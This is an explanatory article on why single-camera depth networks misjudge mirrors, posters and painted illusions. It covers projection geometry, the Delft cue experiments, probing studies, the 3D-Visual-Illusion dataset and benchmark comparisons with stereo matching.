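# How mirrors, reflections and flat pictures fool single-camera depth estimation

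## How a network estimates distance from one photograph

Monocular depth estimation is working out how far away each visible surface is from a single photograph. The result is a depth map, an image of the same size whose pixels hold distances instead of colours. Robots, cars and augmented-reality headsets use these maps because one camera needs less hardware than a pair of cameras or a laser scanner. Early methods relied on hand-designed image features, according to the survey *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The modern approach began when Eigen, Puhrsch and Fergus trained a neural network to output the distances directly, in *Depth Map Prediction from a Single Image using a Multi-Scale Deep Network* (2014).

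These networks have misjudged mirrors and pictures for years. Both are flat surfaces, but a mirror or puddle shows a scene that is somewhere else, and a poster or mural shows one that isn't there at all. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the widely used network MiDaS, listed the problem among its failure cases. When a painting, photo or mirror was prominent in the image, the network often estimated the depth of the scene shown in it instead of the depth of the object itself. This happens partly because of how cameras form images and partly because of how networks learn.

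### Why one image does not fix depth

For a camera at the origin, let Z be the distance straight ahead. A point at (X, Y, Z) appears in the image at u = f·X/Z and v = f·Y/Z, measured from the image centre, where f is the focal length in pixels. Multiplying X, Y and Z by the same positive number leaves u and v unchanged. All the points on one line of sight therefore land on the same pixel, and they can't be told apart by the pixel's position.

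Eigen and colleagues pointed out that infinitely many scenes could produce any one image. Most of those scenes are physically implausible, which makes estimating depth feasible, but overall size remains ambiguous because an ordinary room and an accurate dollhouse can produce the same picture. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler example, a photograph of a blank wall that may be 1 m or 5 m from the camera.

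A printed photograph can produce the same image as the scene it shows. Suppose a camera with a 25 mm lens records an image 36 mm wide, and someone prints it at ten times the size. If they hold the 36 cm print 25 cm in front of the same lens, each printed point lies on the same line of sight as the original point in the scene. Leaving aside focus, lighting and print quality, the camera takes the same picture again. Distances in the original scene may run to hundreds of metres, but the whole print is 25 cm away. A program that receives only the image must give the same answer in both cases, so it gets at least one of them wrong.

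The lens also makes distance ambiguous. An object close to a camera with a short focal length can look the same as one far from a camera with a long focal length. To give distances in metres, a program needs the focal length, which it can read from the image file's metadata or estimate.

What a network can do is settle on a likely scene, using pictorial cues, the hints of distance inside one image. van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, list eight from research on human vision: position in the image, one thing hiding another, texture that grows finer, parallel lines that converge, apparent size, shading, focus blur, and the bluish haze over things kilometres away. Two of these amount to formulas. If an object has true height H and covers h pixels, its distance is Z = f·H/h. With f = 1,000 pixels, a car 1.5 m tall that covers 50 pixels is 30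 m away. Height in the frame works on flat ground: if a level camera stands at height Y and the car's wheels touch the road y pixels below the image centre, then Z = f·Y/y. A camera 1.2 m up and a contact point 40 pixels down again give 30 m. (In their own tests, one network leaned on height in the frame and ignored size.)

Each formula needs a fact that the image does not contain, either the car's true height or the flatness of the ground. A printed car still provides the cue, but the assumption is false. If a car printed 5 cm tall on a poster covers the same 50 pixels, the poster is 1 m away, but using the usual height of a real car in the formula still gives 30 m.

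### The geometry of a picture and of a mirror

The true depth of a picture is the depth of its carrier surface, the real flat paper, wall, road or screen it appears on. If a poster of a 20 m corridor hangs on a wall that is 3 m away and squarely faces the camera, the correct depth is 3 m at every pixel of the pictured corridor.

A second camera beside the first helps because it records the same point at a slightly different horizontal position. The shift between the two positions, in pixels, is the disparity, d = f·B/Z, where B is the spacing between the cameras. With f = 1,000 pixels and B = 12 cm, the disparity is 40 pixels for a point 3 m away, 24 pixels at 5 m and 6 pixels at 20 m.

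Disparity also makes a slanted carrier surface easy to describe. Multiply the plane equation aX + bY + cZ + e = 0 by f/Z to get a·u + b·v + c·f + (e/B)·d = 0. A flat surface in the world is therefore also flat in the coordinates u, v and d, and can be fitted without knowing the focal length or the spacing between the cameras. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, used this to obtain correct depth for web videos of street paintings, prints and screens. They marked the picture and a patch of bare surface around it, fitted a plane to the patch, and replaced the picture's disparity with the plane's. The method assumes that the picture and patch lie in the same plane. They did the marking by hand because automatic segmentation was poor at finding the illusions, and produced 176,530 annotated frames.

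A mirror, by contrast, forms a virtual image behind its surface. Suppose a mirror hangs 3 m straight ahead of the camera, and a lamp stands 1 m from the camera and 2 m from the glass, just far enough to one side not to block its own reflection. Light from the lamp travels 2 m to the glass, leaves at the angle at which it arrived (specular reflection), and travels 3 m to the camera. Traced backwards, the reflected rays meet 2 m behind the glass, so the lamp's virtual image is 3 + 2 = 5 m from the camera. The camera's own reflection is 3 + 3 = 6 m away.

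Anything that has to move through the room needs the distance to the glass, which is 3 m. Yao and colleagues noted that a single-image network may output the distance to either the mirror surface or the reflected scene, and that they could not easily control which.

Two cameras tell the poster from the corridor, but they do not find the mirror. Both cameras record the poster's ink on the wall, with a disparity of 40 pixels, which converts to the correct 3 m. Both record the lamp's reflection at the position of its virtual image, with a disparity of 24 pixels, which converts to 5 m. Sensors other than a single camera therefore need separate treatment in the two cases:

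- A stereo camera measures disparity, by finding the same point in two views, and converts it to distance.
- LiDAR measures how long laser light takes to reach a surface and return, a path that at a mirror may include the detour to the reflected object.
- Radar measures the delay of returning radio waves, and from their shift in frequency how fast a target is approaching or receding.

### How training settles the answer

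Training decides which of the possible scenes a network treats as likely. The oldest scheme uses measured depth. Eigen and colleagues took indoor scenes recorded with a Kinect, a camera that also senses depth, and street scenes from KITTI, a dataset of car-mounted cameras and LiDAR. Their loss, the number that training drives down, was

L = (1/n)·Σ eᵢ² − (λ/n²)·(Σ eᵢ)²

where n is the number of pixels and eᵢ is the logarithm of the predicted depth minus the logarithm of the measured depth at pixel i. The first term is ordinary squared error. The second gives credit when all the errors point the same way. A map in which everything is twice too far has a loss of 0.48 with λ = 0 and of exactly zero with λ = 1. They used λ = 0.5, a compromise between getting the metres right and getting the proportions right.

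Depth sensors leave gaps, often at windows and shiny surfaces, and Eigen and colleagues excluded the missing pixels from the loss. The laser scanner used for DIODE, a more recent dataset, also gets no reading from highly specular surfaces. Because measured depth tends to be missing where there are reflections, a network trained on it gets little correction there.

Rendered scenes have no such gaps, because the computer already has the position of every surface it draws, but they lack realism and variety. Developers work around this by training one network, the teacher, and using its output to train another, the student. For Depth Anything V2, a 2024 network, they trained the teacher only on renders, ran it on unlabelled real photographs, and trained the student to reproduce its output. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept this scheme in *Depth Anything 3* but used many more renders. Where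 they also had sensor readings, they scaled and shifted the teacher's depth map to fit them. If the teacher misjudges depth at a real mirror, the student can learn the same error.

Other methods train without depth labels. *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency* (2016) trains on stereo pairs. The network receives one view and outputs disparities, which the training program uses to shift pixels and build one view out of the other. It then compares the result with the real photograph, which will not match if the disparities are wrong. Training on video replaces the second camera's view with a later frame, and a second network estimates how the camera moved in between. Both methods train the network to predict the distance of the paper for a poster but the distance of the virtual image for a mirror, since only the virtual image's disparity reproduces the other view.

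Ranftl and colleagues combined several kinds of data, including 75,074 frames from 19 stereoscopic feature films. The films were more varied than any laboratory recording, but the distance between the two cameras was unknown, and post-production had often shifted the images sideways. The resulting disparities were therefore correct only up to an unknown multiplier and an unknown offset, so they trained a network whose output has the same two unknowns.

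### Relative depth, metric depth and the error measures

Some networks output relative depth, which gives the correct proportions without units, while others output metric depth, which gives distances in metres. Metric depth is harder to estimate. *MoGe-3* (2026) reports that the same network had a mean relative error of 5.5% for relative depth and 15.0% for metric depth, averaged over nine benchmarks.

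Many relative networks, MiDaS and Depth Anything V2 among them, output an inverse depth, large for near things and small for far ones, like disparity. To compare this output with measured distances, evaluators first align it. They choose one scale s and one shift t for the whole image by least squares:

(s, t) = argmin Σ (s·qᵢ + t − 1/Zᵢ)²

Here qᵢ is the raw output and Zᵢ the measured depth at pixel i, and the aligned depth is 1/(s·qᵢ + t). Suppose the network outputs 1, 3 and 9 at three points that are 5 m, 2.5 m and 1 m away. The inverse depths are 0.2, 0.4 and 1.0, so s = 0.1 and t = 0.1 fit exactly. With real data the fit is never exact. The best-fitting s is then the covariance of q and 1/Z divided by the variance of q, and t is the mean of 1/Z minus s times the mean of q. Networks that output depth directly, such as the single-image version of Depth Anything 3, need the same fit with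 Z in place of 1/Z.

Fitting one scale s and one shift t per image cannot bring the false depth inside a mirror forward without also moving the rest of the room. It can, however, hide an error over a flat picture. If a poster of a corridor fills the frame and faces the camera squarely, the true 1/Z is the same at every pixel, and least squares gives s = 0. This flattens any corridor the network predicted, so it gets a perfect score whatever its output. A fair test has to fit s and t on surfaces outside the picture or score metric depth.

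Papers commonly report four measures. AbsRel is the mean of the depth error divided by the true depth. Delta-1 is the share of pixels where predicted and true depth differ by less than a factor of 1.25. EPE (end-point error) is the mean disparity error in pixels, and bad2 is the share of pixels whose disparity is off by more than 2 pixels. The table shows all four for the mirror above, using the same pair of cameras, when a network outputs 5 m for glass that is 3 m away.

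| Measure | At one mirror pixel | Whole image, if the mirror covers a tenth of it and the rest is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| AbsRel (lower is better) | (5 − 3)/3 = 0.67 | 0.067 |
| Delta-1 (higher is better) | 5/3 = 1.67, above 1.25, so it fails | 90% |
| EPE (lower is better) | 40 − 24 = 16 pixels | 1.6 pixels |
| Bad2 (lower is better) | 16 is more than 2, so it counts as bad | 10% |

The depth and disparity measures weigh errors differently depending on distance. At 30 m, these cameras give a disparity of only 4 pixels. An estimate of 60 m is therefore off by 2 pixels and still passes bad2, although its relative depth error is 100%.

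A serious local error barely changes an average, as the right-hand column shows, and the effect is even smaller when a test set contains few mirrors. In *Plausible Is Not Proven*, Ali, Rayyan and colleagues (2026) measured an AbsRel of 0.051 and a delta-1 of 97.3% for the smallest Depth Anything V2 model on 654 indoor photographs. The failing pixels still formed 6,325 regions of at least 25 pixels.

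### The current models

A depth foundation model is a large network trained on many datasets and intended to work on any image. Depth Anything V2 remains a common reference point for relative depth. ByteDance released its successor, Depth Anything 3, in November 2025. It accepts one image or many, and also comes in single-image and metric versions. Lin and colleagues report that the single-image version raised delta-1 from 86.5% to 98.8% on ETH3D, a laser-scanned benchmark. Marigold is an image generator retrained to output depth. Among metric models, Metric3D v2 needs the focal length as input, while UniDepthV2, UniK3D, Depth Pro and the MoGe series can estimate it. MoGe-3, which refines fine structure in three dimensions, and FoundationGeo, which corrects scale pixel by pixel, came out in July 2026.

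The newest model is Apple's Depth Pro 2, from November 2026, which takes single images or video. Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues (*Depth Pro 2*, 2026) trained it on 19 mostly synthetic datasets. They compared eleven metric models on eleven datasets, and Depth Pro 2 had the best average rank. Such rankings depend a lot on who picks the datasets. *FoundationGeo* (2026) ranks its own model first across seven benchmarks, but that model comes eighth in the comparison by Hu and colleagues when every model receives the true focal length.

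Jiang and colleagues independently tested eleven recent metric models, not including Depth Pro 2, on 4,406 everyday images. They counted an image as a failure if fewer than half its pixels met the delta-1 criterion. The best model, in its best configuration, failed on 7.7% of images. In 78.8% of all failures, the shape of the scene was right and only the scale was wrong, so in principle one known length in the room would correct the whole map. A depth error confined to a mirror covering a tenth of the image would not make the image count as a failure, and one known length would not correct it. Multiplying the map by 0.6 would bring the glass from 5 m to its true distance of 3 m, but it would also move forward every wall that was already in the right place.

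## Which cues the network uses: the Delft experiments

A depth map does not show which cues the network used to produce it. To find out, researchers have to change one cue, keep the others fixed and check whether the estimated distance changes. Van Dijk and de Croon, at Delft University of Technology, ran such experiments in 2019 and knew of no earlier ones. They first tested MonoDepth, the network trained on stereo pairs in *Unsupervised Monocular Depth Estimation with Left-Right Consistency*, and added three more networks for the published version of their paper.

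### Cars pasted into street scenes

Van Dijk and de Croon expected only two of the eight cues on their list to matter much in KITTI's driving images: an object's height in the frame and its apparent size. KITTI's resolution is too low for fine texture or focus blur to help, and the distances it covers are too short for haze to help. On a real road, height and apparent size change together, because a car driving away looks smaller and moves up the image towards the horizon. To separate the two cues, the researchers cut cars out of some KITTI images and pasted them into free spaces in others, such as an empty lane to the left.

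They then shifted each car to as much as three times its original distance. At three times the distance, a car that was 60 pixels tall and touched the road 150 pixels below the horizon should be 20 pixels tall and touch the road 50 pixels below the horizon. In one set of test images, both the car's position and its size changed. In a second set only the position changed, and in a third only the size. Nobody had measured the true distance to a pasted car, so the tests checked whether the estimated distance changed by the right ratio, such as tripling when the car was shifted to three times its original distance.

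When both position and size changed, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct ratio, so the pasting itself caused little error. When only the position changed, the estimates were still roughly right, though slightly too far and more scattered. When only the size changed, the estimates stayed the same, even for a car shrunk to a third of its size, as long as its wheels stayed on the same spot of road.

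Van Dijk and de Croon got the same result for size from the other three networks, which were trained on video or on a mixture of labelled and unlabelled data, so MonoDepth's stereo training is not the cause. They suggested that the cause may be a lack of variety in the training images or the design of convolutional networks. These networks apply the same small filters everywhere in an image, so they handle a shifted object better than a resized one.

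### From the point of contact to a distance

The formula for height in the frame, Z = f·Y/y, follows from the way a camera projects points. If the camera is level and at height Y above flat ground, the point where an object touches the ground is Y below the camera's axis and appears y = f·Y/Z pixels below the horizon. Solving for Z gives the formula. If the camera tilts slightly, the horizon moves from the image centre to a new height, y_h. With y still measured from the centre, the formula becomes Z = f·Y/(y − y_h).

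With f = 1,000 pixels and a camera 1.5 m above the ground, a contact point 100 pixels below the horizon is 1,000 × 1.5/100 = 15 m away. The formula works for a car, a crate or anything else that stands on the road.

Suppose the camera faces a wall 5 m away with a street scene painted on it, in which a car's wheels touch the road 30 pixels below the horizon. The formula gives 1,000 × 1.5/30 = 50 m, ten times the distance to the paint. It is wrong here because it holds only for objects touching the ground the camera stands on, and the painted wheels are 1.35 m above that ground.

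### Tilting the camera

The formula also depends on the horizon's position. A network could find the horizon in each image or could have learned where it usually lies in KITTI, where the camera is fixed rigidly to a car. Van Dijk and de Croon tested this in two ways. They first used unmodified KITTI images, in which the horizon moves up and down by about 10 pixels as the car pitches. They located the true horizon with the car's LiDAR. To estimate the network's horizon, they fitted a line to the road in MonoDepth's disparity map and extended it to zero disparity, which corresponds to infinite distance. The regression slope between the true and estimated horizons was 0.60. A slope of 1 would have meant that the network fully corrected for the tilt, and a slope of 0 that it assumed a fixed horizon.

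For the second test, they cropped the same photograph at seven different heights, which shifted the horizon by up to 30 pixels up or down, equivalent to a tilt of roughly 2 to 3 degrees. This time the slope was 0.71. All four networks underestimated both the shift and sideways tilt.

The missing part of the correction matters most for distant objects. If the horizon moves by 10 pixels and the network accounts for 7 of them, the contact point is in effect 3 pixels off. In the example above, that changes a distance estimate of 15 m by less than half a metre, but it changes an estimate of 50 m to about 45 m or 56 m. When the researchers moved the crop, the estimated disparities of obstacles changed, although cropping leaves an object's distance from the horizon unchanged. This suggests that the networks relied at least partly on an object's position in the frame.

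### The fridge, the dog and the shadow

If a visible contact point is enough for a network to place an object, it should be able to place objects absent from its training data. Van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto images of a road, and MonoDepth output flat road where they stood. When they added a dark shadow under each, both appeared in the depth map, though the fridge appeared only up to the gap between its doors.

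In other tests, MonoDepth detected triangles unlike anything found on a road, at distances that followed their lowest points. It still detected a car after the researchers had erased its interior, apparently filling in the body from the outline. When they removed the bottom edge, it detected only the car's sides, as two thin posts. The researchers then varied the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge across 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the estimated distance to within 10% of the estimate for a realistically textured shape. A white edge did not, even though it contrasted with the road about as strongly. Almost every car in KITTI has a dark shadow under it, which probably explains why the dark edge worked better.

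Changing the colours had little effect on the network's depth estimates. Its error (AbsRel) was 0.124 on normal images, 0.130 in greyscale and 0.128 with false hues. The error rose to 0.244 when van Dijk and de Croon removed all texture by painting every object in the flat average colour of its class. With flat but unrealistic colours it was 0.192, so light and dark regions and the contrast between adjacent regions seem to matter more than realistic colour.

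The preprint tests one network trained on one dataset and states this as a limitation. The published version extends the position, size and tilt tests to four networks, but it still uses KITTI images and tests shadows and texture only on MonoDepth. A network trained on images of suburban German roads could easily have learned a rule that a network meant for arbitrary photographs would not.

### Do newer networks follow the same rule?

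A blog post, *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?*, repeated the experiments on DPT, a network from the MiDaS line that uses a transformer, an architecture that relates all parts of an image to one another. DPT still used the point of contact, but relied on it less than MonoDepth did, and it also used the size of familiar objects. It followed camera tilt better and detected the fridge even without a shadow. These results don't show whether the architecture or the training data caused the differences, because DPT has both a different architecture and far more varied training data, the two possible causes van Dijk and de Croon had suggested.

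Changing the camera's height also tests the position rule. Raising a camera by ΔH lowers an object in the image by f·ΔH/Z pixels without changing its distance, so a network that has learned one height should underestimate distances. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports this error in detectors that place 3D boxes around vehicles in simulated street scenes. For one detector, GUP Net, raising the camera by 0.76 m cut the detection score from 53.8 to 7.2 and made depth estimates 0.63 m too short on average. Supplying the true depths raised the score to 39.0, more than correcting any other single quantity did.

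The error is in the direction the rule predicts, but it is much smaller. In the example with a camera at 1.5 m, the same change would move a contact point at 15 m from 100 to about 151 pixels below the horizon, and a network applying the old height would output 10 m. GUP Net's average error of 0.63 m suggests that it also used other evidence, which kept its estimates close to the true distances.

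*Human-like monocular depth biases in deep neural networks* (Kubota and Fukiage, 2025) compared 64 depth networks with the judgements of 742 people on 654 indoor photographs. People judged points at the bottom of the image to be more than 4 m closer than points at the top that were at the same true depth. Most networks had the same bias in a much weaker form, and some networks trained on KITTI, a dataset of road scenes, had the opposite bias. These biases are errors in estimated depth, so a network could rely heavily on vertical position and still show no bias if the cue suited the scene. The opposite bias in some KITTI-trained networks does suggest that what a network learns about vertical position from road scenes can cause errors indoors.

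Some evidence also suggests that current metric networks take their scale from objects. Jiang and colleagues used a dataset in which a robot arm filmed the same tables twice along the same path, once with objects and once empty. Adding objects reduced the average scale error of ten of the eleven models. This would be expected if current networks use apparent size, but objects also add texture and shape, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of these cues.

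### Cues inside the large models

Pasting objects into photographs tests what a network does. Another approach is to look for the cues in its internal features, the numbers it computes on the way to an output. In *DepthCues*, Danier, Aygün and colleagues (2024) set six tasks, each built around one cue. For each task, they froze a large vision model and trained a small network, called a probe, to solve the task from the model's features alone. If the probe succeeds, the features must contain the information it needs.

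They tested 20 models. Depth Anything V2 had the best average score. DINOv2, which learns from unlabelled images without depth training and is the starting point for many depth networks, also ranked in the top five. The table compares their scores, in percent, with those of the older MiDaS.

| Cue | What the probe must do | MiDaS | DINOv2 | Depth Anything V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevation | Locate the horizon | 71.0 | 79.1 | 83.7 |
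| Light and shadow | Match a shadow to its object | 77.7 | 84.0 | 84.7 |
| Occlusion | Tell whether something partly hides an object | 74.0 | 79.9 | 81.0 |
| Perspective | Locate the vanishing point | 84.9 | 94.5 | 96.9 |
| Size | Tell which of two objects is larger in reality | 77.7 | 83.6 | 83.5 |
| Texture gradient | Tell which of two patches on a textured plane is nearer | 83.8 | 80.3 | 90.0 |

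Guessing would score about 50% on the four tasks that have two possible answers, and the researchers themselves averaged 95% on a sample. Texture gradient was a relative weakness of models trained on single images. CroCo, which learns by reconstructing a scene from a second viewpoint, scored best, at 92.4%. Danier and colleagues flipped the texture images at random so that the probe could not succeed simply by choosing the lower patch.

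Models that scored well on the cues also tended to estimate depth well. Danier and colleagues then trained DINOv2 on the six tasks to see whether learning the cues would improve its depth estimates, and the effect was small. Accuracy on indoor photographs fell from 87.8% to 87.1% with the new features alone and rose to 88.5% with the old and new features together.

Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025, *Into the Rabbit Hull*) decomposed DINOv2's activity into 32,000 recurring patterns, rather than starting from a list of cues, and picked out the patterns that contribute most to a simple depth readout. By blurring, smoothing and filtering the images, they found three main groups of these patterns, which respond to converging lines, to shadows and soft shading, and to abrupt changes in the fineness of texture. A flat picture can contain all of these cues. Eight of the eleven metric models that Jiang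 and colleagues tested build on DINOv2, though further training may have changed which cues they use.

A probe can show that a model's features contain certain information, but not that the model uses it. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) asked eleven models that answer questions about images in words to say which of two objects was closer. In the rendered scenes, height in the frame or apparent size pointed to the wrong object. When height was misleading, Qwen3-VL-8B answered correctly 42.8% of the time, worse than guessing, although a probe on its features gave the correct order in 99.0% of those cases. Strengthening that signal inside the model raised the correct answers to 71.4%, so the information was usable but had too little influence on the model's answers.

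Height was the more misleading cue for eight of the eleven models. In the ordinary photographs that Zou and Marttinen examined, the lower object was closer in 76.3% of pairs with a clear difference in height, while the larger object was closer in only 58.1% of pairs with a clear difference in size. A model trained on such photographs would benefit from favouring height, although Zou and Marttinen do not claim that this is why the models favour it. Perspective also helps these models. *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) controlled nine cues separately and found that adding converging lines to the ground improved depth ordering in most combinations. These models are not depth networks, however, and the strength of each cue may differ between the two.

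### Does using pictorial cues mean being fooled by pictures?

A picture can fool a network only if it contains the cues the network responds to and nothing else in the photograph outweighs them.

A picture can lack the cue the network needs. People would recognise the fridge at once as a solid object, but MonoDepth output bare road when the fridge had no dark edge at its base. A picture's height also matters. If a painted car's wheels are above the height of the camera, they appear above the horizon, where Z = f·Y/y gives no positive distance. Apparent size can give a distance whether the wheels appear above or below the horizon.

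A painter could also make the two cues conflict. Suppose a wall 5 m away shows a car that is 1.5 m tall in real life and should appear 50 m away. The painted car should be 15 cm tall, which is 30 pixels in the image. If the painter makes it 30 cm tall without moving the wheels, its position still indicates 50 m but its size indicates 25 m. The network's estimate would show which cue it uses, and an estimate of 5 m would mean it had detected the wall.

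The Delft experiments cannot show how often that last answer would occur, because a digitally pasted car is not printed on any surface. A real poster has paper, edges and a wall behind it, each of which is evidence that the scene is flat.

The surroundings may be the most useful cue. In the example, the foot of the wall is 300 pixels below the horizon, which the ground-contact formula converts to the correct 5 m. A network that filled in the whole wall from its foot, much as MonoDepth filled in a car from its outline, would get the mural's depth right using a pictorial cue. This works only if the floor is in view. *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI* (2025) gives the example of a lone blue patch, which could be a nearby poster, a distant wall or the sky through a window. Street art filmed with and without its surroundings provides a direct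 test.

A frame or paper edge helps in a similar way, because the pictured road stops there and the wall continues. A mural that runs from corner to corner has no such border. Gloss can also reveal a picture, because a lamp's glare on a glazed poster falls across the pictured corridor without following its walls. Fel and colleagues found DINOv2 features that respond to lighting, lens effects and artistic style across the whole image, so at least some information of this kind is available to networks built on DINOv2. Those networks don't necessarily use it for depth, as the gap that Zou and Marttinen measured shows.

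Print texture is hard to use because a camera can resolve it only at very close range. At distance Z, one pixel covers Z/f, so with a focal length f of 1,000 pixels it covers 5 mm of a wall 5 m away. A print with 150 rows of dots to the inch has a row every 0.17 mm, so the camera would have to be within 17 cm for each row to cover at least one pixel. The texture of the surface that carries the picture is easier to detect. A brick 21.5 cm long covers 43 pixels at 5 m, and if the bricks show through a painted street, they stay the same size even where the street appears to recede. To use this cue, a network has to be good at texture gradients, on which DINOv2 trailed the models trained on several views.

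Networks learn to use such evidence only if training rewards it. In stereo training, the right answer for a poster is the distance of the paper, but a poster that covers 1% of a few images hardly affects the loss. Flat prints can make depth estimates too short as well as too long. In four recordings of flat printed patterns, Jiang and colleagues found depths that were consistently too short in 43 of 44 combinations of model and recording, although each recording was made separately and other differences between them could have contributed. Yao and colleagues found that pictures that imitate deep space consistently misled existing networks.

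## Printed, painted and displayed pictures in controlled tests

Researchers knew flat pictures were a problem years before anyone measured how large it was. In *Playing for Depth*, Haji-Esmaeili and Montazer (2018) wrote that a depth network should treat an advertisement or poster on a wall as a flat object, and that most models had difficulty doing so. They grouped posters with mirrors, car windscreens and apartment windows as features that make scenes misleading.

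They also noticed a cruder error in networks that use shortcut connections to carry fine detail straight from the input to the output. In these networks, the brightness of the image affected the depth map. The hearts on a playing card came out at a different depth from the card, and a man's shirt at a different depth from the man. A network can therefore get a picture wrong because some of the ink is darker, even if it doesn't respond to the space the picture depicts. Haji-Esmaeili and Montazer illustrated these failures but did not measure how often pictures caused them. Measuring that requires convincing pictures and a reliable distance to the surface they appear on.

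### A training set of paintings, prints and screens

Yao and colleagues assembled the largest such collection, the 3D-Visual-Illusion dataset, and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. It covers five types of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, pictures printed or drawn on paper, videos playing on screens, holograms, and mirrors or other specular and transparent surfaces. The training set has 178,912 frames, all but 2,382 of them from web videos.

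The web search produced 5,226 videos with 52 million frames. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, removed the obviously unsuitable ones, and people sorted the rest. They also deleted frames whose illusion a human viewer would not notice, so the dataset leans towards pictures that deceive people as well as networks.

Nobody had measured distances in these videos, so Yao and colleagues started from a monocular network's disparity map and corrected the disparities in the picture's area by fitting a plane to the bare surface around it. The starting map may be wrong near the picture's edge, where false depth can spill over onto the wall. If most points on the bare wall have a disparity close to 40 pixels but a few beside the painting have 30, an ordinary least-squares plane would tilt towards those few. To avoid this, they used RANSAC, which repeatedly picks three points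 at random, fits a plane through them and counts how many other points lie close to it. After many rounds, it keeps the plane with the most points close to it and refits it to those points only.

The correction removes the false relief inside the picture, but it can't make the depth map more accurate than the network's estimate of the surrounding wall. If the network estimates the wrong slant for the whole wall, the corrected picture will have the same error.

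Stereo networks also need a second view, which most web videos don't have. Yao and colleagues made one by shifting each pixel sideways by its corrected disparity, multiplied by a factor that kept at least 90% of the pixels inside the frame. They filled the gaps with an image-completion program. Because the label was used to make the pair, the two agree even where the label is wrong about the actual street.

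They made the remaining 2,382 frames with AI video generators, mainly Sora and Kling. The prompts they published describe rooms with mirrors. Very detailed prompts tended to produce reflections that broke the laws of optics, and moving objects often didn't match their reflections, so they kept the scenes nearly static and the camera movements slow. These frames make up only 1.3% of the training set.

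### Real scenes with a measured surface

The real test set has 617 frames from 72 scenes. Frames from the same scene resemble one another, so the set is closer to 72 independent cases than to 617. Yao and colleagues recorded the images with a ZED Mini stereo camera and the distances with an Intel RealSense L515, a LiDAR depth camera fixed rigidly to it. The L515's laser light reflects off the paper or the painted wall, so the distance it measures does not depend on what the picture shows.

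Because the two devices have slightly different viewpoints, a program converted each L515 reading into a point in space, transferred the point to the stereo camera's coordinates and projected it onto the left image. Where several points landed on the same pixel, it kept the nearest. It filled small gaps, projected the result back to check it against the original readings, and discarded values that disagreed or stood out from their neighbours. The formula d = f·B/Z then gave the true disparity.

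These real scenes contain paintings, pictures and screens but no mirrors, so the scores below cover only flat pictures, although the full dataset includes mirrors. Even if these scenes had included mirrors, the LiDAR might not have measured the true distance to them.

*The 3D Mirage* (2025), a later study of street illusions, objects that the test scenes are small, mostly table tops and indoor walls. The comparison between one camera and two may therefore not hold for larger scenes.

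### How far off the networks were

The table covers several kinds of network. Depth Anything V2 outputs relative depth, so its results need alignment to the true depth. Depth Pro outputs depth in metres, so the table shows its results both with and without alignment.

| Network | Input | EPE (pixels) | Bad2 (%) | Bad5 (%) | Delta-1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2 | One image | 5.81 | 61.45 | 30.57 | 92.86 |
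| Depth Pro | One image | 12.26 | 87.08 | 62.43 | 65.92 |
| Depth Pro, aligned | One image | 4.36 | 44.98 | 24.70 | 93.83 |
| DUSt3R | Several views | 6.74 | 52.89 | 36.61 | 87.09 |
| VGGT | Several views | 6.16 | 53.32 | 37.20 | 78.46 |
| RAFT-Stereo | Stereo pair | 1.62 | 24.32 | 2.97 | 99.18 |

Much of Depth Pro's raw error is unrelated to illusions. Alignment cuts its bad2 from 87.08% to 44.98%, so the network often had the overall scale or offset wrong. The aligned figure better indicates whether Depth Pro got the shape of the scene right, and by that measure it did better than Depth Anything V2.

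Both single-image networks pass delta-1 on about 93% of pixels after alignment, a much better result than on bad2. The two metrics differ this much because the range is short. With the example cameras used so far (f = 1,000 pixels, 12 cm apart), a sheet of paper 1 m away has a disparity of 120 pixels. Delta-1 accepts any estimate between 0.8 m and 1.25 m, while bad2 accepts only 98 cm to 102 cm. A network that gives a printed corridor 10 cm of false relief therefore passes delta-1 but fails bad2. An error of that size would matter for a robot hand reaching for the paper, but not for a car.

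Stereo matching, which computes depth by finding the same point in two camera views, did far better. RAFT-Stereo, a widely used matching network, was off by more than 2 pixels on almost a quarter of the pixels, but most of these errors were small. Only 2.97% of pixels were off by more than 5 pixels, about a tenth of the rate for Depth Anything V2. Some of the smaller errors may come from the measured depth, since calibrating two devices against each other is never exact.

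Yao and colleagues describe training on SceneFlow, a set of rendered stereo pairs, and then on their own illusion frames before running the tests. If only the stereo networks received this extra training, it could explain part of the gap between them and the large pretrained networks. The averages also include the areas around the pictures, so they don't give the error on the pictures alone.

### Why a second view exposes a flat picture

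If the 20 m corridor on the poster were real and began at the wall 3 m away, its near end would have a disparity of 40 pixels and its far end, 23 m away, a disparity of about 5. On the poster, both ends have a disparity of 40. A stereo program tests candidate disparities for each point. At 5 pixels, it compares the far end with the wrong patch of ink in the second image. The far end matches only at 40, so the program calculates the distance to the paper.

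The test is strict at close range and weakens quickly with distance. From Z = f·B/d it follows that a disparity error of Δd causes a depth error of roughly

ΔZ ≈ Z²·Δd/(f·B)

One pixel of disparity therefore corresponds to less than 1 cm of depth at 1 m, 7.5 cm at 3 m and 7.5 m at 30 m. The paint on a mural 30 m away has a disparity of 4 pixels, only 2 more than the far end of a real street extending to 60 m would have. Two cameras have their greatest advantage on the table tops and indoor walls in the test set, and would have a much smaller one on a painted wall at the end of a road.

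VGGT and DUSt3R are large networks that also take more than one photograph and output the three-dimensional scene directly, yet their errors are closer to those of the single-image networks. Yao and colleagues attribute this failure to a strong bias towards monocular cues. RAFT-Stereo bases its estimate on comparing the two images along each row, whereas VGGT combines pictorial cues and differences between views in one learned computation, and nothing forces the result to agree with the matches between the images. The two kinds of evidence usually agree in ordinary scenes, so training rarely penalises a network for following the pictorial cues.

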